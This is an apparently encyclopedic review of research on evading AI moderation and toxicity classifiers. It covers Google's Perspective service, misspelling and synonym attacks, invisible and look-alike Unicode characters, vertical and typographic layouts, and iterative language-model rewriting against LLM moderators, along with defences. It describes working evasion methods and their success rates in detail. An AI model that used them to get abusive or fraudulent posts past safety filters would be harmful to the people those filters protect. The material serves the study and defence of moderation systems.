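The researchers also retrained their own classifiers on 2,000 altered texts, which reduced the attack's success rate to between 11% and 28%. This test has a similar limitation, because the classifiers had seen the same type of altered text in training. When told of the findings, the vendors replied that they would fix the problems in their next versions.

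### Do word replacements keep the meaning?

Many later attacks replace words with supposed synonyms instead of misspelling them. The best known, TextFooler, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextBugger does, and then looks for replacements that have a similar meaning and fit the sentence. A spelling checker can't undo these changes, but critics argue that many of the resulting texts don't keep the original meaning.

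In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether texts altered by TextFooler and a similar attack kept their original meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the researchers considered necessary. Overall, 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors.

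The researchers then made TextFooler stricter, so that readers on average agreed that the meaning was the same and a grammar checker found no new errors. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Most of the drop came from requiring replacement words to be closer in meaning. Removing only that requirement raised the IMDB success rate to 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%.

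The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine word-replacement attacks with 378 participants. Participants labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 88.8% of the originals, and recognized 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-edited. They labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews correctly, which was not significantly worse than for the originals, but only 55.4% of the reviews from two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements.

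*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used replacement methods produced many words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and that similarity scores did not reliably filter them out. This casts doubt on TextBugger's similarity threshold of 0.8. However, some grammatical errors may be hard to avoid. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people chose the replacement words and still introduced additional errors in 34.7% of the texts.

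Most of this criticism doesn't apply to misspellings. Morris and colleagues put them in a separate category, in which the meaning survives as long as readers can work out the intended word. Dyrmishi and colleagues left them out of their study because people notice them easily and software can reverse them. Being easy to notice is a serious problem for someone who writes fake reviews, but it matters less to someone who posts abuse, since the victim will understand a misspelled insult.

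TextBugger's replacement words are open to the same criticism as TextFooler's. They come from a list of words that appear in similar contexts, as words with opposite meanings often do. But word replacements make up only a small part of TextBugger's edits.

### Tests on hate speech in 2025 and 2026

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared misspellings with word replacements on two commercial moderation services, Perspective and OpenAI's. They used 120 hateful texts written by language models and flagged by the services. Three of the researchers then judged whether each of 30 altered texts per attack and service was still hateful towards the same group.

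The percentages they report (84.6%, for example, is 22 out of 26) suggest that they judged only texts that had evaded the service. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives a rough estimate of how often an attack produced a text that was undetected and still as hateful as the original.

| Attack | Perspective: evaded | Still hateful | Both | OpenAI: evaded | Still hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
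| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 76.0% | 59% | 72.8% | 87.5% | 64% |
| TextBugger | 84.9% | 84.6% | 72% | 83.3% | 88.5% | 74% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% | 93.9% | 44.4% | 42% |

On Perspective, TextFooler's lead over TextBugger disappears once the altered text also has to remain hateful. Most of the failures came from changing the name of the targeted group, which is often the word that influences the classifier most. Both misspellings and replacements had this problem. Forbidding TextFooler to change these names solved most of it, and on these estimates TextFooler then did better than either misspelling attack on both services. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the results don't support the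 idea that word replacements generally fail when the meaning has to survive, and an abusive text can remain abusive after losing some of its exact meaning.

TextBugger's success rate on Perspective was higher than the 60.1% in the original test. However, the texts were different and the attack changed 18.1% of the words, compared with 5.6% in the original test, so the higher rate doesn't show that Perspective had become weaker.

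Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 (*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*), after OpenAI had replaced the moderation model that the 2025 study tested. They ran the attacks on the same 120 texts, 120 others drawn at random from the same collection, and 120 from a new collection that they had generated with a partly different set of language models. The table shows the success rates.

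| Attack | Service | 2025 result | Same texts | New sample | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Perspective | 78.2% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepWordBug | OpenAI | 72.8% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| TextBugger | Perspective | 84.9% | 86.6% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
| TextBugger | OpenAI | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% | 80.5% |
| TextFooler | Perspective | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
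| TextFooler | OpenAI | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.5% |

OpenAI's new model was slightly more resistant to TextBugger than the old one on the same texts, but the attack still worked more than three-quarters of the time. DeepWordBug's results show that misspellings alone also remained effective. The original explanation for this, that misspelled words are missing from a dictionary, fits current models less well because they usually split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces or process individual characters.

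Becker and colleagues think the 2025 rates were somewhat too high. Shen and colleagues selected texts with an OpenAI score above 0.055, but counted an attack as successful once the score fell below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts scored below 0.37 before any alteration, and others may have been close to it. The lower rates on the new sample are consistent with the 2025 rates being too high, although with only 120 texts, chance could change a rate by about seven percentage points.

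The 2025 study also tried an attack that queries the service only once per finished text. The researchers collected a service's answers to about 5,800 texts, trained a surrogate on them and ran TextFooler on the surrogate. The resulting texts evaded Perspective 47.1% of the time and OpenAI's service 32.7% of the time. When Becker and colleagues repeated this on the same texts, the rates were 40.3% and 27.4%. As in the original TextBugger test, attacks that could query the service while altering each text did far better.

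Query limits slowed those attacks but didn't stop them. Becker and colleagues kept to Perspective's free allowance of one request per second, and TextBugger needed an average of 183 seconds per text.

Recent attacks on commercial sentiment services use other methods and measure success differently. *HQA-Attack* (2024) uses only the labels returned by Google's and Alibaba's services. It follows the approach of the Boundary Attack on images, so the paper compares attacks by how similar the final text is to the original. Liu and colleagues tested a transfer attack on the same two companies' services. They prepared several altered versions of each text and counted a success if any of them fooled the service, which is easier to achieve than success in TextBugger's transfer test, where each text had one attempt.

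## Google's Perspective toxicity service from 2017 to its closure

Perspective has an unusually long public record of attacks. Researchers first evaded it in February 2017, the month it launched. TextBugger evaded it 60.1% of the time in 2018, and researchers were still testing it in September 2026, shortly before it closed. Google changed the model repeatedly over this period, often without notice, so the tests did not all target the same version.

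### The score and the decision

Jigsaw developed Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and several other attributes. To train the first model, the developers collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

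*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) traces how the service became a standard tool. It was free and came to cover 18 languages, and publishers such as The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

The score is not the probability that a comment is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 17%:

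(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17

Sites therefore have a reason to set high thresholds, which spare harmless comments but also make evasion easier. The Coral Project's comment software warns the writer and rejects the comment if its score exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default. It skips the check if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to respond. For the forum software Discourse, the suggested thresholds are 0.85 for asking writers whether they really want to post and 0.9 for alerting moderators.

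Such warnings give an attacker label-only feedback, because the writer can reword the comment until the warning disappears.

### Nine phrases in February 2017

At launch, a demonstration website let anyone type a phrase and see its score. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) used it for a query attack with score feedback in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine insulting phrases about climate change, Brexit and the US election from the site's own examples and edited the insults by hand, repeating or swapping letters, putting a dot inside a word or spacing out its letters. The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, below all the thresholds above.

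Random misspellings worked less well, so the attacker had to try several. But an edit that disguised a word in one phrase usually disguised it in others, so the attacker could collect successful edits in a dictionary and reuse them.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted "not" before the insults. The negated phrases still scored between 65% and 84% for toxicity, although they no longer insulted anyone. This is the opposite kind of error, and it doesn't help someone who wants to post abuse, because negation changes the true label. A site would wrongly flag all nine negated phrases at a threshold of 0.5, four at 0.8 and none at 0.9.

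The experiment showed that evasion was possible and took little skill. It couldn't show how often evasion would succeed, because Jigsaw had picked the phrases for display and the researchers didn't report how many edits had failed. They also didn't ask readers whether the altered phrases were still easy to understand.

### Automatic edits in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) automated the edits, which let them test whole collections of comments. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers. Two took short runs of characters as input, and five took whole words.

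The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful comments that the classifier detects with the share of comments it flags that are actually hateful. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that detects no hateful comments scores 0. The table shows a character-based classifier for Wikipedia comments and two word-based neural networks trained on the same collection of tweets.

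| Edit to hateful comments | Character-based | Word-based (CNN+GRU) | Word-based (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Two letters swapped inside words | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Letters replaced by digits | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Spaces inserted in words | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| All spaces deleted | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Common English words added at the end | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
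| Words typical of harmless comments added at the end | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Deleting the spaces turns a comment into one long word that a word-based classifier does not recognize, but a character-based classifier still receives most of the same letter sequences. Adding words works against both types because they classify the text as a whole, while a hateful comment remains hateful however much harmless text follows it. Gröndahl and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in treating hate speech detection as classification.

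Retraining on edited comments restored most of the lost performance, except in word-based classifiers when the edit deleted all the spaces. For character-based classifiers, removing spaces from both the training and test data made spacing edits ineffective and lowered the F1 score by at most 0.03.

The researchers then used Perspective to score Hosseini's misspelled versions of the nine phrases again. They also tried a new edit, which deleted all the spaces and added the word "love". The table gives the average score, with the range in brackets.

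| Version of the nine phrases | February 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.85 (0.79–0.91) | 0.94 (0.88–0.99) |
| Hosseini's misspellings | 0.14 (0.02–0.20) | 0.72 (0.38–0.94) |
| Spaces deleted, "love" added | – | 0.34 (0.15–0.37) |

Google had clearly updated the model. Only one of the nine misspelled phrases would still have scored below a threshold of 0.5, but six would have scored below Coral's default of 0.8. The phrases had been public for over a year, so the developers could have trained the model on them. Better scores on them therefore don't prove that the model handled new misspellings equally well, and TextBugger's results from the same year suggest that it often didn't.

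The new edit brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the level under which Perspective described a comment as unlikely to be toxic. Eight scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective gave most random and misspelled words a score of 0.34, so the model probably recognized nothing in the run-together phrases and returned a default score, which was below every threshold in common use.

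### A model without a dictionary

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's attempt to solve the problem of unknown words. The model has no fixed vocabulary and reads a comment as a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte.

At each position i, the model considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It turns each block into a list of numbers X and calculates a weight P for each block length b, with the four weights adding up to 1. The model then represents the position by the weighted average

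x̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_b,i · X_b,i

During training, the model learns which block lengths to favour in which contexts, so it builds its own word parts. A misspelling affects only the blocks near the changed letter. The model then merges neighbouring positions to save time, and a transformer processes the result. The developers first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, using about 4.6 billion comments and messages and ordinary web pages, and then trained it on comments with toxicity ratings.

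To test robustness, the researchers took a public collection of English comments and replaced each letter, with a probability of up to 50%, with a symbol or string that people could still read as that letter. They also deleted some vowels. They compared the new model with the existing Perspective model and two other language models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. All four performed about equally well on unaltered comments and worse as more letters were replaced, but the new model was best at every level of alteration. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, its area under the curve on such comments returned to the original 0.86.

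This is good evidence that reading bytes helps against disguised spelling, but the test was easier than a real attack. The program replaced letters at random, while an attacker who sees the scores keeps only the replacements that work. All the replacements were visible, so the test didn't cover invisible characters. A better ranking of comments also doesn't show how many toxic ones would fall below a site's threshold.

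When Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021, it served ten newly added languages, while English stayed on the old model. For English comments, the new model was available only through a separate, experimental score. Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to it over time.

Results from outside Google are less encouraging. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a new benchmark after the update and found that Perspective had serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language. In the two HateBench studies, misspellings alone still got more than 70% of hateful English texts past the service. This doesn't contradict Google's test, because the HateBench attacks had access to the service's scores.

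### The 2026 study of negation

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, report that Perspective "has not significantly improved" since Hosseini's experiment. They studied only negation. They made two test sets, of 382 and 418 comments, by taking comments from Jigsaw's public collections and inserting "not" before the words that contributed most to toxicity. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective rated 0.3% of each set, or about one comment, as non-toxic.

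Their defence leaves Perspective as it is and adds a program around it:

1. Write out contractions, so that "isn't" becomes "is not".
2. Use grammar software to find the words that each "not" applies to, and cut the comment into negated and ordinary segments.
3. Ask Perspective to score each segment.
4. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, replace its score s with 1 − s.
5. Average the segment scores, weighting each by its share of the words.

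This method raised the share of comments rated non-toxic to 82% on the smaller set and 87% on the larger. A version that estimates the weights from additional queries to Perspective did about as well (84% and 86%). Replacing the negated words with antonyms worked for only 37% to 42% of the comments, partly because many swear words have no antonym.

Reversing the score of a negated insult makes sense, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. Perspective gave the first of Hosseini's negated phrases a score of 0.80, and the defence lowered it to 0.107. Averaging the segments without reversing any scores already lowered it to 0.198. The averaging would dilute real insults as well. Suppose a comment has a four-word insult that scores 0.95, followed by a harmless 16-word segment with a "not" in it that scores 0.05. The average is

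(4/20) × 0.95 + (16/20) × 0.05 = 0.23

so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would let the comment through. The defence could therefore make it easier to hide abuse by adding harmless words, as Gröndahl and colleagues did.

The evaluation couldn't reveal this problem because every comment in both test sets counted as harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored 100%. Some of the comments probably weren't harmless. Alexiou and Mertoguno describe one that remained highly toxic because only two of its offensive words had been negated. Perspective's real error rate on these sets is therefore lower than 99.7%, but measuring the difference would require human ratings.

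Their finding is compatible with Google's. Lees and colleagues tested whether the model recognizes abuse in disguised spelling, but they did not test negation. Reading bytes helps a model find an insult but has no obvious benefit for detecting that the insult is negated. A model that recognizes insults more reliably might even give negated ones higher scores. The first of the nine phrases scored 84% in 2017 and 95% in the 2026 study, while its negated version rose from 73% to 80%.

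However, the claim that Perspective "has not significantly improved" is wrong as a general statement, because Gröndahl's scores for the misspelled phrases had already shown a large improvement by 2018. The 2026 study also gives no dates for its tests, and its web references have access dates from April 2022. Its measurements may be several years older than its publication, so they are weak evidence about the service in its final year.

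False alarms matter most on sites that reject comments automatically. According to Alexiou and Mertoguno, Google advised against using Perspective this way because its models made too many errors. Coral's plugin nevertheless rejects comments automatically by default.

### Comparing results across years

Most researchers used Perspective to measure toxicity, not to study the service. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. The other 18 critiqued the service. All the papers depended on a model that Jigsaw retrained without version numbers or a full list of changes, and users couldn't keep using an older version.

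Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings. According to the scores published with the collection in 2020, 21,744 of them were toxic. When they rescored the same texts in February 2023, only 11,676 were. Many of the changes corrected obvious errors. For example, the score of a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang dropped from 0.87 to 0.01.

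Suppose a researcher tests an attack on these texts by comparing the original texts' scores from 2020 with the altered texts' scores from 2023. An attack that changed nothing would appear to succeed on about 46% of the toxic texts. Researchers can avoid this mistake by scoring both versions at the same time.

Success rates from different years still aren't necessarily comparable. A new model may give all toxic comments lower scores, so that smaller changes push them below the threshold. To separate this effect from differences in the attack or the texts, researchers have to rerun the old attack on the old texts, as the 2026 HateBench study did.

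Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then only about six months old. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place. For another published method, a toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and the researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop.

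### What the closure ends

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and that it won't help users move to another service.

After Perspective's closure, nobody can repeat a query attack on it. Researchers also can't check whether an attack computed on a surrogate transfers to it, test the negation defence on abusive comments, or find out how the final model would have scored Hosseini's misspellings.

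Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. The archive includes record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original collections. It shows how the service rated existing comments shortly before it closed, but researchers can't use it to score newly altered comments.

Researchers could use the archive to train a surrogate that imitates Perspective. The 2025 HateBench study trained one with roughly a thousandth as many of the service's responses. Attacks on such a surrogate would be repeatable, but without access to Perspective, nobody could verify that they would have worked on it. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, which would make that check possible for any version released.

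## Text that people can read and moderation systems misjudge

People read the shapes on a screen, while a classifier receives the numbers that the computer uses to store the characters. In Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, the word "garden" is stored as 103, 97, 114, 100, 101, 110. If a writer replaces the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, the second number changes from 97 to 1072, but the word looks the same on the screen.

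The change also affects the next step, in which a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or common parts of words). The tokenizer would probably treat the ordinary "garden" as one token but break the version with the Cyrillic letter into several pieces that the model has rarely seen together.

Readers also see layout, such as bold words or words arranged in a column, but a text classifier receives a single sequence of tokens.

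### Invisible and look-alike characters

By 2019, researchers knew that replacing letters with similar-looking ones misled language models while hardly affecting people, as *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied changes that readers can't see at all. They distinguish four kinds:

- characters that take up no space on the screen
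- characters that look like others, as in the "garden" example
- control characters that make the displayed order of the letters differ from the stored order
- control characters that delete text from the display but leave it in the stored version

The attacker may make up to five such changes per text and uses a query attack to choose them. The search, called differential evolution, starts with 32 random sets of changes, each described by a list of numbers p. In each round, it creates a challenger to every set by combining three others:

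p_new = p_a + F · (p_b − p_c)

F controls the size of the step. Each new set takes some of its numbers from this formula and the rest from an existing set, which it replaces if it misleads the model at least as much. Ten rounds take about 350 queries.

Three of the four kinds of change reduced the performance of IBM's open-source toxicity classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic Wikipedia comments. The fourth, invisible characters, had no effect, probably because the tokenizer ignored them. Boucher and colleagues also found weaknesses in three commercial services. They tested Perspective with 50 comments and the Google and Microsoft translation services with 20 sentences each. These tests were small and date from 2021, so they are weak evidence about current versions.

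The attacker saw the toxicity classifier's scores but may not have needed them. A targeted attack on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another succeeded 80.0% of the time with scores and 79.6% with labels only. In attacks on images, having only labels usually lowers the success rate much more.

Criminals used invisible characters before researchers studied them as attacks on machine learning. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tested them on popular commercial text services, describes a 2018 phishing method that hid malicious links from Microsoft's Office 365 filters. Such attacks work only if the characters survive delivery. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked this and found that invisible and look-alike characters survived both SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android and iOS.

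### Vertical words and the source of feedback

Like TextBugger, *VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) first finds the word that matters most to a classifier, but it then writes that word vertically, leaving the letters unchanged. It repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

Most studies of query attacks assume that the attacker gets feedback from the same classifier that makes the final decision. Websites rarely reveal their classifier, so Rusert also tested attacks that used feedback from a different one. The table shows average accuracy on film reviews for three classifiers run on the researcher's own computers. BERT-ATTACK replaces words with suggestions from a language model.

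| Attack | Feedback from the attacked classifier | Feedback from another classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 9.5% | 66.5% |
| TextBugger | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VertAttack | 15.7% | 47% |

BERT-ATTACK was the strongest attack when it could query the classifier it was attacking, but VertAttack transferred best to other classifiers. Always choosing the more common label would have given 53.3% accuracy, so those other classifiers got almost no useful information from the vertically written reviews.

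This kind of failure helps an attacker get offensive posts past a classifier if the classifier labels text as harmless when it can't interpret it. Three classifiers flagged 77% to 78% of a set of offensive posts before the attack. They flagged at most 1.3% when the attack used feedback from the classifier being tested, and 13% to 28% when it used feedback from a different one.

To test readability, Rusert asked three online workers to judge the sentiment of each of 100 altered reviews, without telling them to read vertically. The majority judgment was correct for 77% of the altered reviews and 81% of the originals. Readability also depends on the website, because many sites remove the extra spaces and line breaks that keep the letters in position.

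### The June 2026 study of typography

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, tested thirteen moderation systems from six vendors, including commercial services and downloadable models. Their attacker has an ordinary user account, knows nothing about the system's design, and learns only whether the system judged a text safe or unsafe.

The attack hides a short harmful sentence in a favourable review, for example of a hotel or a film, and uses typography to make the sentence stand out to readers. The researchers varied whether the harmful words stayed whole (three options), where they appeared in the review (six) and how they looked (six, including bold and coloured text), which gave 108 layouts.

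The researchers used two surveys to find the most readable layouts. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of texts and said which made the harmful content easier to recognize. They kept 21 layouts and showed them to another 250 people, who typed out any harmful content they found. Ten layouts had a recognition rate of at least 80%, and the best had 92%.

Participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through a website would probably notice less of it. The participants rarely raised false alarms, reporting harmful content 2.7% and 3.4% of the time in two control surveys with only harmless texts.

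The attacker doesn't need to repeat the surveys for each message. The program tries the most readable layout first and moves to the next only if the system flags the text. The table shows how often ten of the systems detected the harmful content when the attacker had one attempt. The ranges cover five categories: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults.

| System | Unaltered texts detected | Altered texts detected |
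|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75–98% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 45–75% | 0% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65–97% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75–100% | 0–1% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

With up to three attempts, the attack reduced the detection rate to below 1% using layouts that at least 86% of participants could recognize. Limiting queries would therefore do little to stop it.

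Typography accounts for only part of the effect. On Perspective, mixing the harmful words into a harmless review was enough to evade detection about 70% of the time, and the most readable layout raised this to 99%. Gröndahl and colleagues had already hidden abuse this way in 2018. Colours and highlighting don't reach a service that receives only plain characters, so they help the human reader more than they directly mislead the service.

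Yang and colleagues report that adjusting the decision threshold did little to protect Perspective and Azure, because it either caught few of the altered texts or caused too many other errors. The attack also worked with harmful sentences of up to 20 words. Azure missed about 99% of the altered texts in that test, compared with 83% to 88% in the main test, so the exact rates depend on the sample.

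The comparison with older attacks is less convincing. In this study, TextBugger evaded Perspective 32.5% of the time and OpenAI's moderation service 18.9%, while HateBench (2025) reported rates above 80% for both. Perspective also missed 6% to 38% of the unaltered texts, depending on the category, so many of TextBugger's apparent successes may not have been due to the attack. The older attacks were also tested without a friendly review surrounding the harmful sentence.

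### Language-model moderators and older classifiers

The same study tested four older toxicity classifiers based on BERT and similar models. These classifiers are much smaller than current language models and were trained only for this task. They detected 60% to 69% of the unaltered texts and 15% to 20% of the altered ones after one attempt. Most of the newer systems in the table did better on unaltered texts but worse on altered ones. Llama Guard, for instance, detected at least three-quarters of the unaltered texts in every category but none of the altered ones.

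TextBugger's misspelled texts evaded language models much less often than Perspective. They evaded GPT-4o 7.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 5.2%. The models' broad language training probably helps them recognize misspelled words, but it did not help them detect a harmful sentence in an otherwise harmless review.

### EvoHarmBench and reusable rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested an attacker who learns from rejected posts. The researchers collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them. The posts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users away from the platform. The researchers sorted them into 229 groups of posts with similar meanings and disguises.

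The attack looks for one rewriting strategy for each group, such as using metaphors or words that sound alike, instead of a separate solution for each post. It works in rounds:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. Another model compares the rewrite with the original and scores how recognizable the harmful intent still is.
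4. A third model examines the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts.

The score for strategy s on a group of n posts is

Score(s) = (1/n) · Σₓ bₓ · cₓ

where bₓ is 1 if the rewrite of post x passes the moderator and 0 if not, and cₓ is the score for preserved intent. A rewrite that passes only because it has become harmless therefore earns little or nothing. In the final results, a success requires bₓ = 1 and cₓ of at least 0.5.

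The table shows the success rates before rewriting and after twelve rounds. Without rewriting, the intent is unchanged, so the success rate is the share of posts that the moderator misses.

| Moderator | No rewriting | After 12 rounds | Abuse only, after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
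| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The moderation systems missed many posts even before the attack rewrote them, because the people posting had already disguised their text. Even if all of these posts also counted as successes after rewriting, the attack must have got at least 68% of the originally detected posts past the systems, on average.

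Smaller models did worse, with the attack's success rate averaging 91.2% across three models and their retrained versions. Retraining on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled harmful or harmless lowered that rate from 92.2% to 89.1% on one model but slightly raised it on the other two.

Human reviewers checked the readability scores on 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. The automatic check had classified 272 of these as still harmful, and the reviewers agreed on 228 (83.8%). They also found harm in 128 of the 166 it had rejected. These results don't support Jian and colleagues' conclusion that their success rates are a lower bound. If the same proportions applied to the average success rate of 80.3%, the rate by human judgement could be from 67% to 83%, depending on how many of the remaining rewrites had passed the moderator.

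An ordinary user would probably get less feedback than the attacker in this test, because a website may say that it has blocked a post but is less likely to explain why in detail. The targets were also general language models with moderation instructions that the researchers wrote, rather than the complete moderation systems of real platforms.

The attack also needs a capable language model that complies with the rewriting request. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded 73.0% of the time when a DeepSeek model rewrote the posts, but only 39.9% with Qwen3-32B, barely more than the 37.1% without rewriting. With GPT-5.5, the rate fell to 12.3%, mainly because the model refused or made the posts harmless.

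Rewrites developed against one moderator succeeded 49% to 55% of the time against another. The second moderator would have missed 32% to 37% of the original posts anyway, so the rewriting added only 14 to 21 percentage points. The researchers did not test whether a strategy also works on new posts, which it would have to do to be reusable.

### False alarms on altered Chinese text

EvoHarmBench contains only harmful posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would score perfectly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also included harmless and ambiguous texts in *SinoGlyphBench*. They altered Chinese characters by writing their parts separately or replacing parts with similar shapes from other scripts, then compared the decisions of 12 language models on the original and altered texts.

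Altering characters raised the rate at which the models missed harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate at which they wrongly flagged other texts by 4.7 points. Changing the words that determined whether a text was harmful hurt the models' performance more than changing the words around them. Two people identified the original characters 99.1% of the time, even without context.

The increase in missed harmful texts is much smaller than the 42-point rise in EvoHarmBench. Wang and colleagues didn't adapt their alterations to each model's answers, which probably explains part of the difference.

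### Cleaning the text

The simplest defence is to clean the text before the classifier receives it. A program can remove invisible characters, apply control characters so that the stored text matches the display, and replace look-alike characters with the usual letters.

*Data interference* (2025) describes normalization forms, Unicode's procedures for converting equivalent characters to a single standard version. All of them treat different ways of storing the same character as equivalent. The broader forms also cover stylistic variants, so they turn a circled letter into the plain letter. They don't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". These are different letters, so look-alikes need a separate table.

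Cleaning can damage ordinary text. The broader forms of Unicode normalization turn 5² into 52. Removing invisible characters would break Persian spelling, which uses one to separate certain letters, and many emoji, which use another to join their parts. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would corrupt Russian words. Replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets would be safer, but it would miss words written entirely in look-alikes.

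Cleaning the text can also fail once the attacker knows about it, as with spelling correction against TextBugger. In one of Rusert's tests, software that removed spaces and recombined words raised a classifier's accuracy on vertical text from 14.7% to 49.2%. When the attacker used the same software while choosing how to change the text, accuracy fell to 4.7%.

A program that reversed the vertical writing restored accuracy to between 83% and 88%. Rusert then defeated it by putting random letters in some of the blank spaces. At the highest density of letters tested on people, accuracy fell to between 40% and 66%, but the texts also became hard to read. The majority of three workers judged the sentiment correctly in only 47% of cases, about the same as guessing. Rusert stresses that at least one worker was right in 83% of cases, but if three people guessed between two answers, at least one would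 be right 87.5% of the time. This version of the attack therefore works largely by making the text unreadable.

### Reading the rendered text

Another defence is to turn the text into an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR), and send the result to the classifier. Boucher and colleagues tested this on a translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each kind of change. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike characters. But OCR sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the standard measure of translation quality by 6.2% on unaltered sentences translated from English into French. The drop could be different for other languages or for moderation.

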